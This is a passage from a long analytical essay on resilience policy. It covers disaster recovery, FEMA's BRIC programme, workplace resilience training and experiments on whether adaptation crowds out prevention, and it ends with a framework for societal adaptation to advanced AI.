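Another project nearby suggests that officials could have reduced the danger of landslides at the source while also giving people something they wanted. The European Union and the charity Christian Aid were paying to replace loose trees on a hillside with banana trees, which would hold the soil and provide an income.

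Grove reached similar conclusions elsewhere in Jamaica. *Agency, Affect, and the Immunological Politics of Disaster Resilience* challenges the claim that participatory programmes empower the people who take part. *Adaptation machines and the parasitic politics of life in Jamaican disaster resilience* describes the agency's staff at work in Kingston's garrison districts, poor neighbourhoods with close ties to political parties, where they encountered a way of life that was already highly adaptable, but not in ways their programme could easily use. Grove's access to the agency makes his description of its work unusually reliable, but his account of its purpose is less reliable. He sometimes writes as if an officer's objection to dredging showed that the state feared the villagers' freedom.

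Giving residents more control would not guarantee a fair result. *Other Dark Sides of Resilience*, a study of community disaster committees in Oceania, describes some people supporting the committees' distribution of goods and others manipulating it. A village committee has its own powerful families, and a household without ties to them may prefer to deal with an official from the capital.

Praise for resilience has also continued in Jamaica. After Hurricane Melissa in 2025, Prime Minister Andrew Holness acknowledged the severe damage but emphasised the strength of the Jamaican people. Global Policy Journal's *Hurricane Melissa Shows How Recovery Overshadows Risk Reduction* objects that a community's ability to cope is not a success. It asks how many lives the country might have saved by spending on resilience before the storm instead of on a catastrophe bond, which pays out afterwards. Its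 criticism of the praise is consistent with its call for more resilience.

### Groups that organised around resilience

Some groups have used disaster relief or the language of resilience for their own purposes. After Hurricane Sandy, activists from Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against economic inequality, set up a relief network called Occupy Sandy. They collected and delivered supplies from churches in Brooklyn and described their work as mutual aid, not charity. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned a study of the network, *The Resilient Social Network* (2013), which drew on interviews. The study estimated that Occupy Sandy had 60,000 volunteers at its peak and attributed much of its success to social media and the lack of a formal hierarchy.

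The study is good evidence that people with radical politics can organise an effective response to a disaster. It is also an example of what Walker and Cooper feared, because a security agency could learn from the activists' methods while ignoring their views on capitalism. But the department's interest did not harm the families who received blankets, and a study of relief work could not show whether those families later made political demands.

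In New Zealand, Cretney and the geographer Sophie Bond studied Project Lyttelton, a community group in a port town near Christchurch, after the earthquakes of 2010 and 2011. The group already ran a time bank, through which members exchange hours of help instead of money, and members used it to help one another after the earthquakes. Cretney and Bond argued that such groups can give resilience a more radical meaning, in which recovery is a chance to build a different kind of economy. This counts against Neocleous's view that resilience is by definition opposed to resistance. It is weaker evidence that coping leads to change, because Project Lyttelton already wanted a different economy before the earthquakes.

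### Learning from those who refuse

In *Don't call me resilient again!*, a title taken from Washington's campaign, Kaika (2017) criticizes the New Urban Agenda, a plan for cities that United Nations members adopted in 2016. She argues that its goals are new but its methods, mainly indicators and "smart" technology, have already failed. She also objects to a definition by the Rockefeller Foundation and the consultancy Arup, under which people in a resilient city survive and thrive "no matter what stresses or shocks they encounter". Her objection is that planners who accept any stress have no reason to ask who is causing it.

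Kaika compares resilience to a vaccine that lets people take larger doses of inequality and pollution. The comparison is odd, because a vaccine protects the person who receives it, and people living beside a polluted river would want one that kept them from getting ill. She presumably means that the protection is partial and that governments will use it as an excuse not to deal with the pollution, but she offers no direct evidence that governments would respond this way.

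More usefully, she proposes that researchers and planners spend less time building consensus and more time studying where people refuse what officials offer, because a refusal shows what needs to change. In one of her examples, residents of Roșia Montană in Romania joined talks about a mining project, then concluded that their presence only made it look legitimate. In another, a Spanish group called the Platform for Mortgage Affected People fights evictions in court, physically blocks them and moves evicted families into empty bank-owned buildings.

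Kaika's most surprising example comes from Thessaloniki in Greece, where the water company's trade union opposed its privatisation. Campaigners tried to win the auction rather than refuse to take part. They calculated that citizens could buy the company if each contributed 136 euros, and they persuaded investors to guarantee a bid with 1bn euros. The privatisation agency ruled the bid illegal, but the campaigners went to court, and she credits them with preventing the sale after a referendum.

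Kaika chose these cases because they support her argument, so they can't show how often refusal works. They also concern a mine, mortgages and a water company, where protesters could identify someone able to stop what they objected to. A flooded household may have no one like that to oppose, or may find them only after years of argument about who built the levee. Refusing help in the meantime can be very expensive. The Heissers gained about $50,000 by contesting their valuation, which they could do only because they had applied for the grant.

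## Statistics on who gains and who pays

Road Home shows the effect of one formula in one state. In *Damages Done*, the sociologists Howell and Elliott (2019) followed households across the United States for 14 years to find out whether disasters generally make wealth more unequal.

### Wealth after disasters

Howell and Elliott used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has tracked a representative sample of American families since 1968. Their main analysis covers 3,408 women, one per household, whom interviewers questioned about every two years between 1999 and 2013. A separate analysis of men gave similar results. The survey recorded each family's wealth, meaning everything it owned minus its debts, and the county where it lived. Howell and Elliott added data on the property damage that floods, storms and other natural hazards had caused in each county.

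They then compared similar people in counties with different amounts of damage, adjusting for age, education, marriage, home ownership, neighbourhood and wealth in 1999, among other things. Their model gives these average changes in wealth:

| | County with $100,000 of damage | County with $10bn of damage |
|---|---|---|
| White | +$26,000 | +$126,000 |
| Black | +$19,000 | −$27,000 |
| Latino | +$72,000 | −$29,000 |
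| Other, mostly Asian | +$21,000 | −$10,000 |

White people gained $7,000 more in wealth than Black people in areas with very little damage, and $153,000 more in areas with a lot of damage. Homeowners' wealth rose as local damage increased, while renters' wealth fell.

The damage levels in the two columns, $100,000 and $10bn, differ by a factor of 100,000. In the model, each tenfold increase in damage is associated with roughly $20,000 more for a white person and $9,000 less for a Black person.

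Some people get richer when a disaster hits their county. Howell and Elliott attribute this to the insurance payments, cheap loans and public investment that disasters also bring in, which go mostly to people with property. Renters may lose their jobs, have to move, or pay higher rent because there are fewer homes. This explanation comes from earlier case studies, and they could not confirm it with the survey.

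Federal aid seemed to widen the racial wealth gap. Among counties with the same damage, white people gained $55,000 more in those that received $900m from FEMA than in those that received $1,000, while Black people gained $82,000 less. Howell and Elliott blame a system built around restoring private property, though they also say that people need the aid.

### What else could explain the link with aid

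The weakest part of Howell and Elliott's study is its measure of aid. They knew how much went to each county, but not whether a particular person received any or had a damaged home. They describe FEMA's grants to households, but the source they cite summarizes Public Assistance, which mainly pays state and local governments to clear debris and repair public property. If all their figures come from it, the results are weak evidence about the cheques FEMA sends to families.

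Counties also don't receive aid at random. Suppose two counties each lose $50m of property, and one copes without federal help. In the other, the storm also closes the largest employer, so the governor asks for federal aid. When renters there lose their jobs, their losses will be correlated with the aid, although the closure caused both. Howell and Elliott adjusted for property damage but had no measure of business disruption.

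Most of the pattern appeared as damage and aid changed over time for the same person, so permanent differences between people or places, such as the wealth of coastal counties, are less likely to explain all of it. Other effects of the same storm, such as a factory closing, could still explain part of it.

The data also lack insurance payouts. Adjusting for premiums barely changed the racial difference, but two families who pay the same premium can receive very different sums. Adjusting for race, education and earlier wealth together also made the link between aid and renting too weak to distinguish from chance.

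The study is good evidence that wealth becomes more unequal where disasters do more damage, and weaker evidence that federal aid is a cause. It doesn't test resilience policy, because it has no measure of what counties did to prepare.

### Who received BRIC money

The Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) programme, which pays for works such as flood walls before a disaster happens, is closer to what the critics have in mind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026), it was the country's largest competitive fund of this kind. In four rounds from 2020 to 2023, communities asked for $15.7bn and FEMA selected projects worth $4.6bn.

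Most of the money in the national competition was due to go to places that already had plenty of staff and expertise. Headwaters Economics' *Rising demand for FEMA's BRIC program far exceeds available funding* sorts counties by an index of local government capacity. High-capacity counties were due to get $3bn, or 76%, and low-capacity counties $157m, or 4%. Some of this difference reflects population, and the analysis doesn't give figures per person. New York City's $429m, for example, comes to only about $50 per resident. But the analysis classes a project serving several counties by the one with the lowest capacity, so 4% probably overstates the low-capacity share.

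An application could take a year or more to prepare, and the applicant usually had to find a quarter of the cost. FEMA also required most projects to show that their benefits exceeded their costs. The projected savings from a wall can be far larger if it protects a hundred houses worth $500,000 each than if it protects a hundred worth $100,000 each. Road Home had the same problem, but after the flood rather than before it. *Building Resilience, BRIC by BRIC*, from the environmental group NRDC, found that early selections tended to protect valuable property and were mostly outside the counties with the most vulnerable residents.

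However, NRDC's later analysis, *The Role of Local Capacity in Who Receives BRIC Funding*, found that applications from more socially vulnerable counties were more likely to get through FEMA's initial selection in each of the first three rounds. Applications from low-capacity counties were somewhat more likely to get through in two of the three. The analysis covers only places that applied, and adjusts for things like the size of the request.

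Both findings can be true. Suppose well-staffed counties submit 100 applications for $10m each and FEMA selects 20%, while poorly staffed counties submit ten for $2m each and FEMA selects 30%. The poorly staffed counties have the better success rate but get $6m out of $206m, or about 3%. This could have happened without FEMA's reviewers favouring rich places, because much of the inequality arose before they opened an application. Peck and Tickell's phrase "responsibility without power" fits a county that is allowed to apply for protection but lacks the staff to complete an application.

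### The cancellation and the courts

On 4 April 2025, FEMA (2025) announced that it was ending BRIC, which it called "wasteful and ineffective" and too concerned with "political agendas". Twelve days later, FEMA (2025) added that most of the funding had gone "to only a few states". The complaint was fair, since California, New York and Louisiana had taken half of the latest round. But the agency planned to leave about $3.6bn in its fund for disaster response and recovery rather than offer the money to the states that had missed out. It said it would work on a new approach to reducing damage in advance.

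Two-thirds of the counties that lost funding had voted for President Trump, according to CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order*. The article calls this disproportionate, but Trump won more than four-fifths of all American counties, so by that measure the counties that voted for him fared slightly better than average. More important here, the same analysis found that the cut hit vulnerable communities in the Southeast especially hard.

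In this case the government withdrew protection by cancelling a resilience programme, whereas critics usually expect a government to promote resilience while it withdraws protection. The money was to move from adaptation, such as flood walls, to relief, leaving towns to pay for their own walls or go without.

Twenty states sued in July 2025. FEMA's acting head told the court that the agency "has not ended the BRIC program", which is hard to reconcile with its press release. In December, Judge Richard Stearns ruled that the administration had ended it unlawfully. Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* explains that he objected to the diversion of the money to relief and to FEMA's refusal to spend a minimum amount on prevention each year. His ruling did not require FEMA to fund any particular project, and in March 2026 he had to issue another order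 to enforce it.

FEMA (2026) reopened applications later that month, offering $1bn for two years' funding. It also stopped paying for hazard planning and ended its direct technical assistance, so that the programme "maximizes state and local responsibility for resilience". In the previous round, FEMA had chosen 67 communities and 23 tribal nations for that assistance. The new rules give priority to first-time applicants and "impoverished communities", and no state may receive more than 15% of the total. Even with the cap, three states could take 45% between them, compared with half before. The priority for impoverished communities also does little to help those that can't produce an application.

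The backlog of old projects remained after the programme reopened. By late March 2026, FEMA had legally committed only $1bn of the $4.6bn in projects it had selected. CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* cites a September report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal spending, that put the backlog at $2.2bn. Chris Currie, a director at the office, said many projects could not continue because their costs had doubled. Emergency managers in California said some communities had given up on their projects.

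The federal government still pays for some disaster recovery and mitigation. In November, Lawrence (2026) reported in *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* that FEMA was offering $400m to reduce flooding and had awarded nearly $900m in recovery and mitigation grants, while continuing to shift responsibility to local governments.

### Training people to be resilient

Employers can ask for resilience much more directly than FEMA does. A hospital with exhausted nurses might hire more of them, or it might offer its current staff a course on managing stress. Critics see the course as responsibilization because it makes nurses responsible for the effects of a schedule they didn't set. Whether such courses help nurses is a separate question, which researchers have studied extensively.

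In *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (2023), an early version of his study, William Fleming of Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre complained that this research was often too small or poorly designed, or focused more on economic results than on employees' health. The published version, *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024), uses a survey of 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations to compare workers who had taken part in programmes for individuals with workers who had not. The programmes included mindfulness, resilience and stress management, relaxation classes and wellbeing apps, according to the publisher's press release, *Do individual-level mental health interventions improve employees’ wellbeing?* (2024).

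Participants were no better off on several measures of how they felt. The differences were close to zero, and participants in some programmes did slightly worse. The results were similar across job levels and industries.

Burnout is common among American physicians, and hospitals have often responded with resilience training. *Resilience and Burnout Among Physicians and the General US Working Population* (West et al., 2020) reports a survey of 5,445 physicians and 5,198 people in other jobs. On a two-question resilience scale from 0 to 8, physicians averaged 6.49 and other workers 6.25, so a shortage of resilience is unlikely to explain the profession's high rate of burnout.

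Resilience still seemed to matter among physicians. Each extra point on the resilience score was associated with 36% lower odds of burnout, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 39%. But 29% of the physicians with the highest possible score were burned out. If training could raise every physician to that score, and if the score really protects people, burnout would fall from a little under half of the profession to 29%. That would be a big improvement, and more than any course is likely to achieve, but most of the burnout would remain. The true benefit may be smaller, since burnout probably also makes people rate themselves as less resilient.

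### Why surveys and trials disagree

Training looks more beneficial in trials than in Fleming's survey. Vanhove and colleagues (2016), in *Can resilience be developed at work?*, combined 37 studies of workplace programmes, not all of them randomised, and found an average benefit of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical worker from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. The benefit was 0.26 soon after the programme but only 0.07 at later follow-ups. A Cochrane review by Kunzler and colleagues (2020), *Psychological interventions to foster resilience in healthcare professionals*, found a larger gain in resilience scores of 0.45 standard deviations immediately after training. However, it rated the certainty of this evidence as very low and found little or no evidence that wellbeing improved.

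The disagreement may come from who signs up. Suppose that most workers rate their wellbeing at 6 out of 10, but those who choose a stress course start at 5.5, and the course raises them to 5.8. A survey taken afterwards will show participants 0.2 points below everyone else, although the course helped. In a trial, researchers would randomly assign stressed workers to the course or a control group, and would correctly find a gain of 0.3 points.

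The Wellbeing Research Centre suggests that such selection explains the small negative results, because people with worse mental health joined the programmes and didn't get the intended boost. But the same selection could also hide a small benefit, and even a sample larger than 46,336 would have this bias.

Trials can instead overstate the benefit of training, because their participants have usually agreed to take part, skilled trainers often run the sessions, and people who know they have had the training may give more hopeful answers afterwards. An app that an employer buys for 10,000 staff may be much worse than the course tested in a trial. The trials are therefore better evidence of what a good course can do than of what employers actually provide, for which Fleming's survey is the better guide. Taken together, the trials and the survey most plausibly suggest that training gives some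 people a small benefit that often fades.

Even a course that works can shift responsibility from the employer to the nurse, who may feel better for a few weeks and still have the same rota. A trial that compares the course with no course can't show whether hiring more staff would have done more. Neither Fleming nor West and colleagues recorded whether employers who offered training did less about workloads.

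### How to tell whether resilience policy is to blame

Unequal outcomes are well documented, both in household wealth after disasters and in the distribution of BRIC grants. The evidence that resilience policy caused them is much weaker, because Americans were unequal before these programmes began and few researchers have compared places that had a programme with similar places without one.

FEMA turned down most applications to BRIC's national competition, so researchers could compare towns that narrowly won a grant with towns that narrowly lost, and follow the rents, debts and wealth of residents in both. They could also compare towns whose selected projects went ahead after BRIC was cancelled in April 2025 with towns whose projects stopped. That comparison would need more care, because the projects furthest along at the time probably belonged to the towns with the most staff.

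## Experiments on whether adaptation crowds out prevention

Critics of resilience fear that governments will do less to remove a danger if they help people cope with it. Doing less is sometimes sensible, so participants in an experiment are not necessarily making a mistake if their support for prevention falls.

### When less prevention is reasonable

Suppose a town has a 10% chance each year of a flood that would do £100m of damage. Its expected loss, the probability of the harm times its size, is £10m a year. Better drainage would halve the probability, and flood barriers would halve the damage.

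| Expected loss per year | Without barriers | With barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Without drainage | £10m | £5m |
| With drainage | £5m | £2.5m |

Either measure alone saves £5m a year. Once the town has one, adding the other saves only another £2.5m, because the first has already reduced the losses.

If each measure costs £3m a year, the town should adopt just one. Its costs and losses total £8m with either measure, £8.5m with both and £10m with neither. A planner who drops the drainage scheme after the barriers go up has therefore made no error. But if each measure costs £2m, the total is £7m with one and £6.5m with both, so the town should keep the drainage scheme even though the barriers have made it less valuable. The calculation is based on the town being able to recover from the flood, and it leaves out who pays, which mattered so much in the earlier valley example.

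The distinction between the two measures comes from economics. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) called reducing the chance of a loss "self-protection" and reducing its size "self-insurance". In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) apply the same terms to what countries do for their security. Self-protection is close to prevention and self-insurance to adaptation, but a homeowner who fits a better lock lowers her own risk of burglary without doing anything about burglary in general.

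Ehrlich and Becker also argued that protection against losses does not always make people careless. If an insurer charges less for a house with good locks, the owner has a reason to fit them, so buying insurance can lead to more prevention. This works only if the insurer can check the locks. Flood barriers cost the same however likely a flood is, so they don't give anyone a similar reason to improve the drains.

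A planner who has been misled is in a different position. Suppose the barriers reduce the damage by only 5%, but the council believes they reduce it by 90%. Drainage would still save £4.75m a year, but the council thinks it would save only £0.5m, so it will turn down a worthwhile scheme that costs £3m. Telling the council the truth about the barriers should change its decision, but would not change the decision of a council that had already judged them correctly. Researchers can use this difference to find out which kind of crowding out an experiment has produced.

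### A small nudge and a carbon tax

A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people as free to choose as before. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who helped popularize nudges, wrote that he knew of almost no support for the view that nudges replace stronger policies. The only reference he had seen was to a newspaper article by George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* recounts that David Hagmann and Emily Ho read his comment, were puzzled that nobody had tested the question, and designed an experiment with Loewenstein.

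In six experiments published in 2019, participants imagined that they were policymakers. They read about a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon emissions and a nudge that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. In the first experiment, some participants could only accept or reject the tax, and 70% accepted it. Others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% chose the tax, alone or with the nudge.

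| Participants and set-up | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| Second online sample, cost mentioned briefly | 72% | 63% |
| Second online sample, cost emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| Third online sample, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Third online sample, pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Fourth online sample, tax or nudge asked about first | 61% | 43% |
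| Graduates of a public policy school, tax or nudge asked about first | 76% | 59% |

Neither difference in the second sample was large enough on its own to rule out chance, but the pattern across the experiments is fairly convincing. The pension nudge did not lower support for the carbon tax, as it should have if people simply disliked adopting two policies at once. Asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge either. The effect also appeared among the graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced public policy, so expertise did not prevent it.

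In the last experiment, Hagmann and colleagues tried to prevent the nudge from reducing support for the tax. Support was 70% among people who considered the tax first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first. Another group also considered the nudge first, but learned that it would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. In this group, 72% supported the tax. Support was 73% in a group told that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. About four in five people supported the nudge, regardless of what they had read.

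At least part of this crowding out was a mistake caused by bad information. Participants in most of the experiments thought the nudge was about as effective as the tax or more effective, and being told otherwise raised support for the tax. But even people who already rated the tax as more effective became less willing to adopt it when they could have the nudge, so mistaken beliefs don't fully explain the result. The result for tax cuts is harder to interpret, because a promise of lower taxes might make a carbon tax more popular even when nobody has mentioned a nudge, and no group received the promise alone.

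These experiments bear on adaptation only by analogy. Enrolling people in green electricity by default is itself prevention, because it reduces emissions at their source. Participants gave up a strong preventive measure after hearing about a weak and painless one. A flood barrier might have the same effect if people see it as an easy alternative to prevention, but it might also remind them of flooding.

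### Learning about adaptation

Anthony Giddens wrote in 2009 that environmentalists had until recently treated adaptation as taboo because they feared that discussing it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* (Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash, 2018) describes two opposite possibilities. Discussing adaptation could reduce support for cutting emissions by making climate change look manageable, or information about what adaptation costs could make people more aware of the problem.

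Reading about adaptation could lead the same person to expect less damage from a flood but to think a flood more likely, and the two effects could cancel out. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of a £100m flood would expect to save £5m by halving the probability. She then reads an article about flood barriers, which teaches her that they would halve the damage but also persuades her that floods are twice as likely as she had thought. With the barriers, she would face a 20% chance of losing £50m, so halving the probability would still save £5m. Her support for prevention might not change, even though she understood everything she read.

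Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014), in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, asked one group about ways of adapting to sea-level rise in their own area and didn't ask another group these questions. People in the first group were more willing to reduce their own emissions, for example by flying less, whether or not they believed strongly in climate change. There was weaker evidence that they also became more supportive of emissions cuts in general. Evans and colleagues' explanation is that thinking about the local coast made the threat feel closer.

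*Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments. In the first, participants read one of three versions of a news article about an irrigation technology, which presented it as a way to use water efficiently, to reduce emissions or to withstand drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than those who read either of the others, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. The second experiment, about air conditioning in public buildings, did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment found evidence that learning about adaptation lowered support for cutting emissions.

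A British experiment in the summer of 2014 used a wider range of measures. Each of its 800 participants read a text about either reducing emissions or adapting to climate change, which gave the main responsibility either to individuals or to the government. On average, the texts made no difference to support for emissions cuts. However, among people who had not been very worried about climate change, those who read about adaptation were more likely to believe in climate change and more willing to act. Among worried people, the text about reducing emissions tended to do better. These differences were small compared with the effect of people's initial worry.

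Everybody in the British study read about one response or the other, so there was no comparison group that read about neither. If both texts had made people slightly complacent, the results would have looked the same.

The largest set of experiments produced similar results to the smaller ones. In *Climate Adaptation and Climate Mitigation Do Not Undermine Each Other*, Urban, Vačkářová and Badura report five experiments with 4,800 participants in four countries. They used Bayesian statistics to measure the strength of the evidence, and found no evidence that attention to adaptation reduced efforts to cut emissions, or that attention to cutting emissions reduced efforts to adapt. They found weak evidence that focusing on adaptation first made people more inclined to cut emissions, probably because it made them worry more.

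Most of this research relies on what people say they would do or support. A much larger experiment on Facebook, with about 340,000 people, tested whether they would support a big American environmental charity. Some saw messages about geoengineering, which includes schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Like adaptation, reflecting sunlight could reduce the harm while emissions continue. The messages generally made people no more or less supportive than ordinary messages about climate change did, although extreme messengers and wording could make a difference.

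The nudge lowered support for the tax, but news of adaptation did not lower support for cutting emissions. One likely reason for the difference is that Hagmann and colleagues asked people to decide on two policies, whereas most of the adaptation experiments gave people information and then asked about their attitudes. Voters who read about a sea wall can favour emissions cuts without giving anything up, but a treasury has to decide what to fund. A useful experiment would let people choose a carbon tax, a sea wall, both or neither, with the price of each stated.

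Another reason is that a nudge reassures people that the problem is small enough for a default setting to solve, while a sea wall reminds them that the sea is rising. If that is right, the critics should worry more about governments that make preparation sound easy than about those that describe a danger frankly while preparing for it. The evidence so far gives little support to the claim that merely talking about adaptation crowds out prevention, but very little of it covers what happens once people have paid for their protection.

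### Buying one's way out

In *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026) had 7,504 university students in 34 countries play a game in groups of four. Each group had two rich players, who started with 120 units of money, and two poor players, who started with 80. Over ten rounds, they could put money towards private protection, which cost 60 and covered one person, or shared protection, which cost 160 and covered the whole group. Anyone with neither at the end lost their remaining money.

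All four players would finish with more under shared protection than under private protection. If each player contributed 40 to shared protection, each rich player would finish with 80 and each poor player with 40, a total of 240. If everyone bought private protection, each rich player would finish with 60 and each poor player with 20, a total of 160.

The average group finished with only 86. About three in five groups paid for shared protection, but in four-fifths of those groups at least one player had also bought private protection, so some of the money was wasted. Rich players bought private protection 62% of the time, compared with 32% for poor players, and contributed a smaller proportion of their wealth to the shared fund. Poor players ended up with no protection 16% of the time, compared with 6% for rich players. It made no difference whether the rich players got their money from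 a lottery or from their score on a task.

This experiment cannot measure crowding out, because it had no comparison group without the option to buy private protection. Malthouse and colleagues summarise earlier games, played by students in the Netherlands, that come closer. In one, private options weakened support for the shared solution and widened inequality, particularly when some players had better access to them. In another, groups were often willing to abolish the private option, and contributions to the shared solution then rose.

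The players had answered questions to check that they understood the rules, so telling them the facts would probably not have helped much. A rich player who buys her own protection may know that sharing is cheaper, but she doesn't trust the other three to pay, and if they don't, she loses everything. This is why first-round contributions made a large difference. Each extra unit that a group put into the shared fund at the start raised its odds of success by about 11%.

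The game therefore supports the critics in a way that the surveys don't. If wealthy residents of the flooded valley can raise their own houses, they have less reason to pay for drains, and their poorer neighbours may be unable to pay for the drains alone. Private protection is complete in the game, which exaggerates the problem, because most real barriers leave some damage that drains would prevent. The game also leaves out government, such as a council that can tax everybody for the drains instead of relying on voluntary contributions from the richest residents.

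The effect also depends on who buys the protection. If the council bought the same barriers for every house, rich residents would not be protected while their neighbours remained exposed. Collectively funded adaptation may still lower the value of prevention, as in the town example, but it doesn't divide the people who would have to campaign for prevention.

### Individuals and systems

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein extended the argument from experiments to their own profession's work in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, published in Behavioral and Brain Sciences. An i-frame approach attributes a social problem to how individuals behave and tries to help them behave better. An s-frame approach focuses on the system of laws, prices and institutions in which they act. Both men had spent years on i-frame work, and they concluded that it had produced disappointing results and drawn attention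 away from reforms that could do much more.

They also argued that this suits companies which would lose from regulation. The oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which encourages people to examine their own flights and heating before they think about oil companies. Decades earlier, American packaging and drinks companies backed campaigns that blamed litter on the people who dropped it. Companies that sell throwaway bottles would much prefer such campaigns to a law requiring deposits.

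Chater and Loewenstein fear that small preventive acts by individuals will displace large ones by governments. This is close to the charge of responsibilization, but it isn't quite a claim about adaptation, because someone who flies less to reduce her carbon footprint is engaged in prevention, like the members of Neighbourhood Watch. Some experimental evidence supports the fear too. The political scientist Seth Werfel found in 2017 that reminding people of what they had already done to save energy lowered their support for government action on climate change.

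The corporate examples are good evidence of motive, since a firm that pays for a campaign presumably expects to gain from it. They are much weaker evidence that the campaigns worked, because they don't show that the public would have demanded regulation without the advertisements.

Several commentaries published with the article objected that the two frames are hard to separate. Automatic enrolment in a pension works on individuals' inertia, but it takes a law to make every employer offer it. Others argued that efforts to change individuals can prepare the way for changes to the system, as warnings about smoking probably did for bans on smoking in public places. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who developed the idea of nudging with Thaler, answered similar criticisms in *The Rhetoric of Reaction Redux*. He doubted that nudges generally hinder larger reforms, and pointed out that governments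 can pursue both.

Much of this disagreement is about what would happen without the nudge. A nudge that lowers support for a carbon tax by ten points could do serious damage if a legislature is about to pass the tax, but if the legislature has no intention of passing one, the nudge displaces nothing and saves some emissions. Chater and Loewenstein reply to the second case that reforms look impossible partly because experts have spent so long offering easier alternatives. They may be right, but a five-minute survey can't test a claim about decades of politics.

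### What voters reward

Politicians could neglect prevention even if no campaign diverted anyone's attention, because voters may not reward it. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness beforehand. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

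This evidence is observational, and governments do not hand out relief at random. Preparedness spending was also far smaller than relief spending, which made any effect on votes harder to detect. Still, the pattern is plausible, because families know whom to thank for a cheque after a flood but may never learn that a new culvert kept their street dry.

In the terms used here, much of what Healy and Malhotra call preparedness is adaptation, since it reduces the damage from storms that nobody can stop. Their evidence therefore suggests that relief crowds out adaptation. The administration's attempt to move BRIC's money into the disaster relief fund would fit the incentive they describe. Prevention at the source probably fares even worse, because its benefits are harder to see and the people who pay for it are often well organised. But this also weakens the case against resilience policy, because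 if voters would not have rewarded prevention anyway, cutting a flood wall programme is unlikely to produce more prevention.

### The missing experiment on AI

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether hearing about AI resilience changes support for regulating AI. The climate results are a poor substitute because most people have heard about emissions cuts for decades and already have opinions about them. Opinions about licensing AI developers are probably less settled, so they may be easier to change in either direction.

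The existing experimental designs could easily be adapted to AI. One group of participants could vote on a rule requiring outside safety tests before a developer releases a powerful model. A second group could vote on both that rule and a public course in recognising cloned voices, and could choose both. If the course lowered support for the rule, a third group could be told that the course does nothing to make the models safer. Anybody who runs such a course could already tell people this. In the carbon tax experiment, a similar warning barely reduced support for the nudge.

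## What AI resilience plans say and whom they ask to act

AI resilience is society's capacity to withstand and adapt to the effects of advanced AI, as opposed to changes to the AI systems themselves. Plans for it can be compared, like flood plans, by who has to act, who pays and whether they name the source of the harm. Governments wrote the disaster plans, while much of the writing on AI resilience comes from researchers and AI companies, who can propose duties and offer money but can't oblige anyone to act.

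### From the laboratory to the victim

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways of reducing harm from AI, a framework that later work draws on. *Capability-modifying interventions* change what AI systems can do or who has access to them. For instance, a developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or release it gradually. *Adaptation* takes the systems and their spread as given and changes something else so that they do less harm.

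One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing personal emails to a company's staff, gains access to its files and sells weapons secrets to a foreign government. They divide the path from invention to damage into five stages, and somebody could intervene at each.

| Stage | Kind of intervention | In the email example | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Capability-modifying | Build a model that refuses to write such emails | AI developer |
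| Diffusion | Capability-modifying | Cut off customers who break the rules | AI developer |
| Use | Adaptation (avoidance) | Hide staff contact details, or threaten criminals with punishment | Targeted company, state |
| Initial harm | Adaptation (defence) | Train staff to spot the emails, and limit who can open secret files | Targeted company and its staff |
| Impact | Adaptation (remedy) | Plant false documents among the real ones | Targeted company |

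The AI developer acts only in the first two rows. In the remaining rows, the state and the criminal's target have to act, although the target had no part in making the model. An arms manufacturer can probably afford to do so, but a small charity that gets the same emails may not be able to.

Bernardi and colleagues compare their distinction with the one between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, but the two match only loosely. They count threatening criminals with prison as adaptation, although it stops the harm from arising and puts the burden on the criminal. In the terms used for floods, both this and a law against election interference, which they also list, would be prevention. Critics therefore can't assume that every AI "adaptation" leaves exposed people to cope.

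Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation largely because training AI models is getting cheaper. By one estimate they cite, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6m in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required. As costs fall, a rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability would have to reach more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. Safeguards inside the models also offer incomplete protection, because some developers leave them out, users find ways round them, and a thief could steal a model and remove them.

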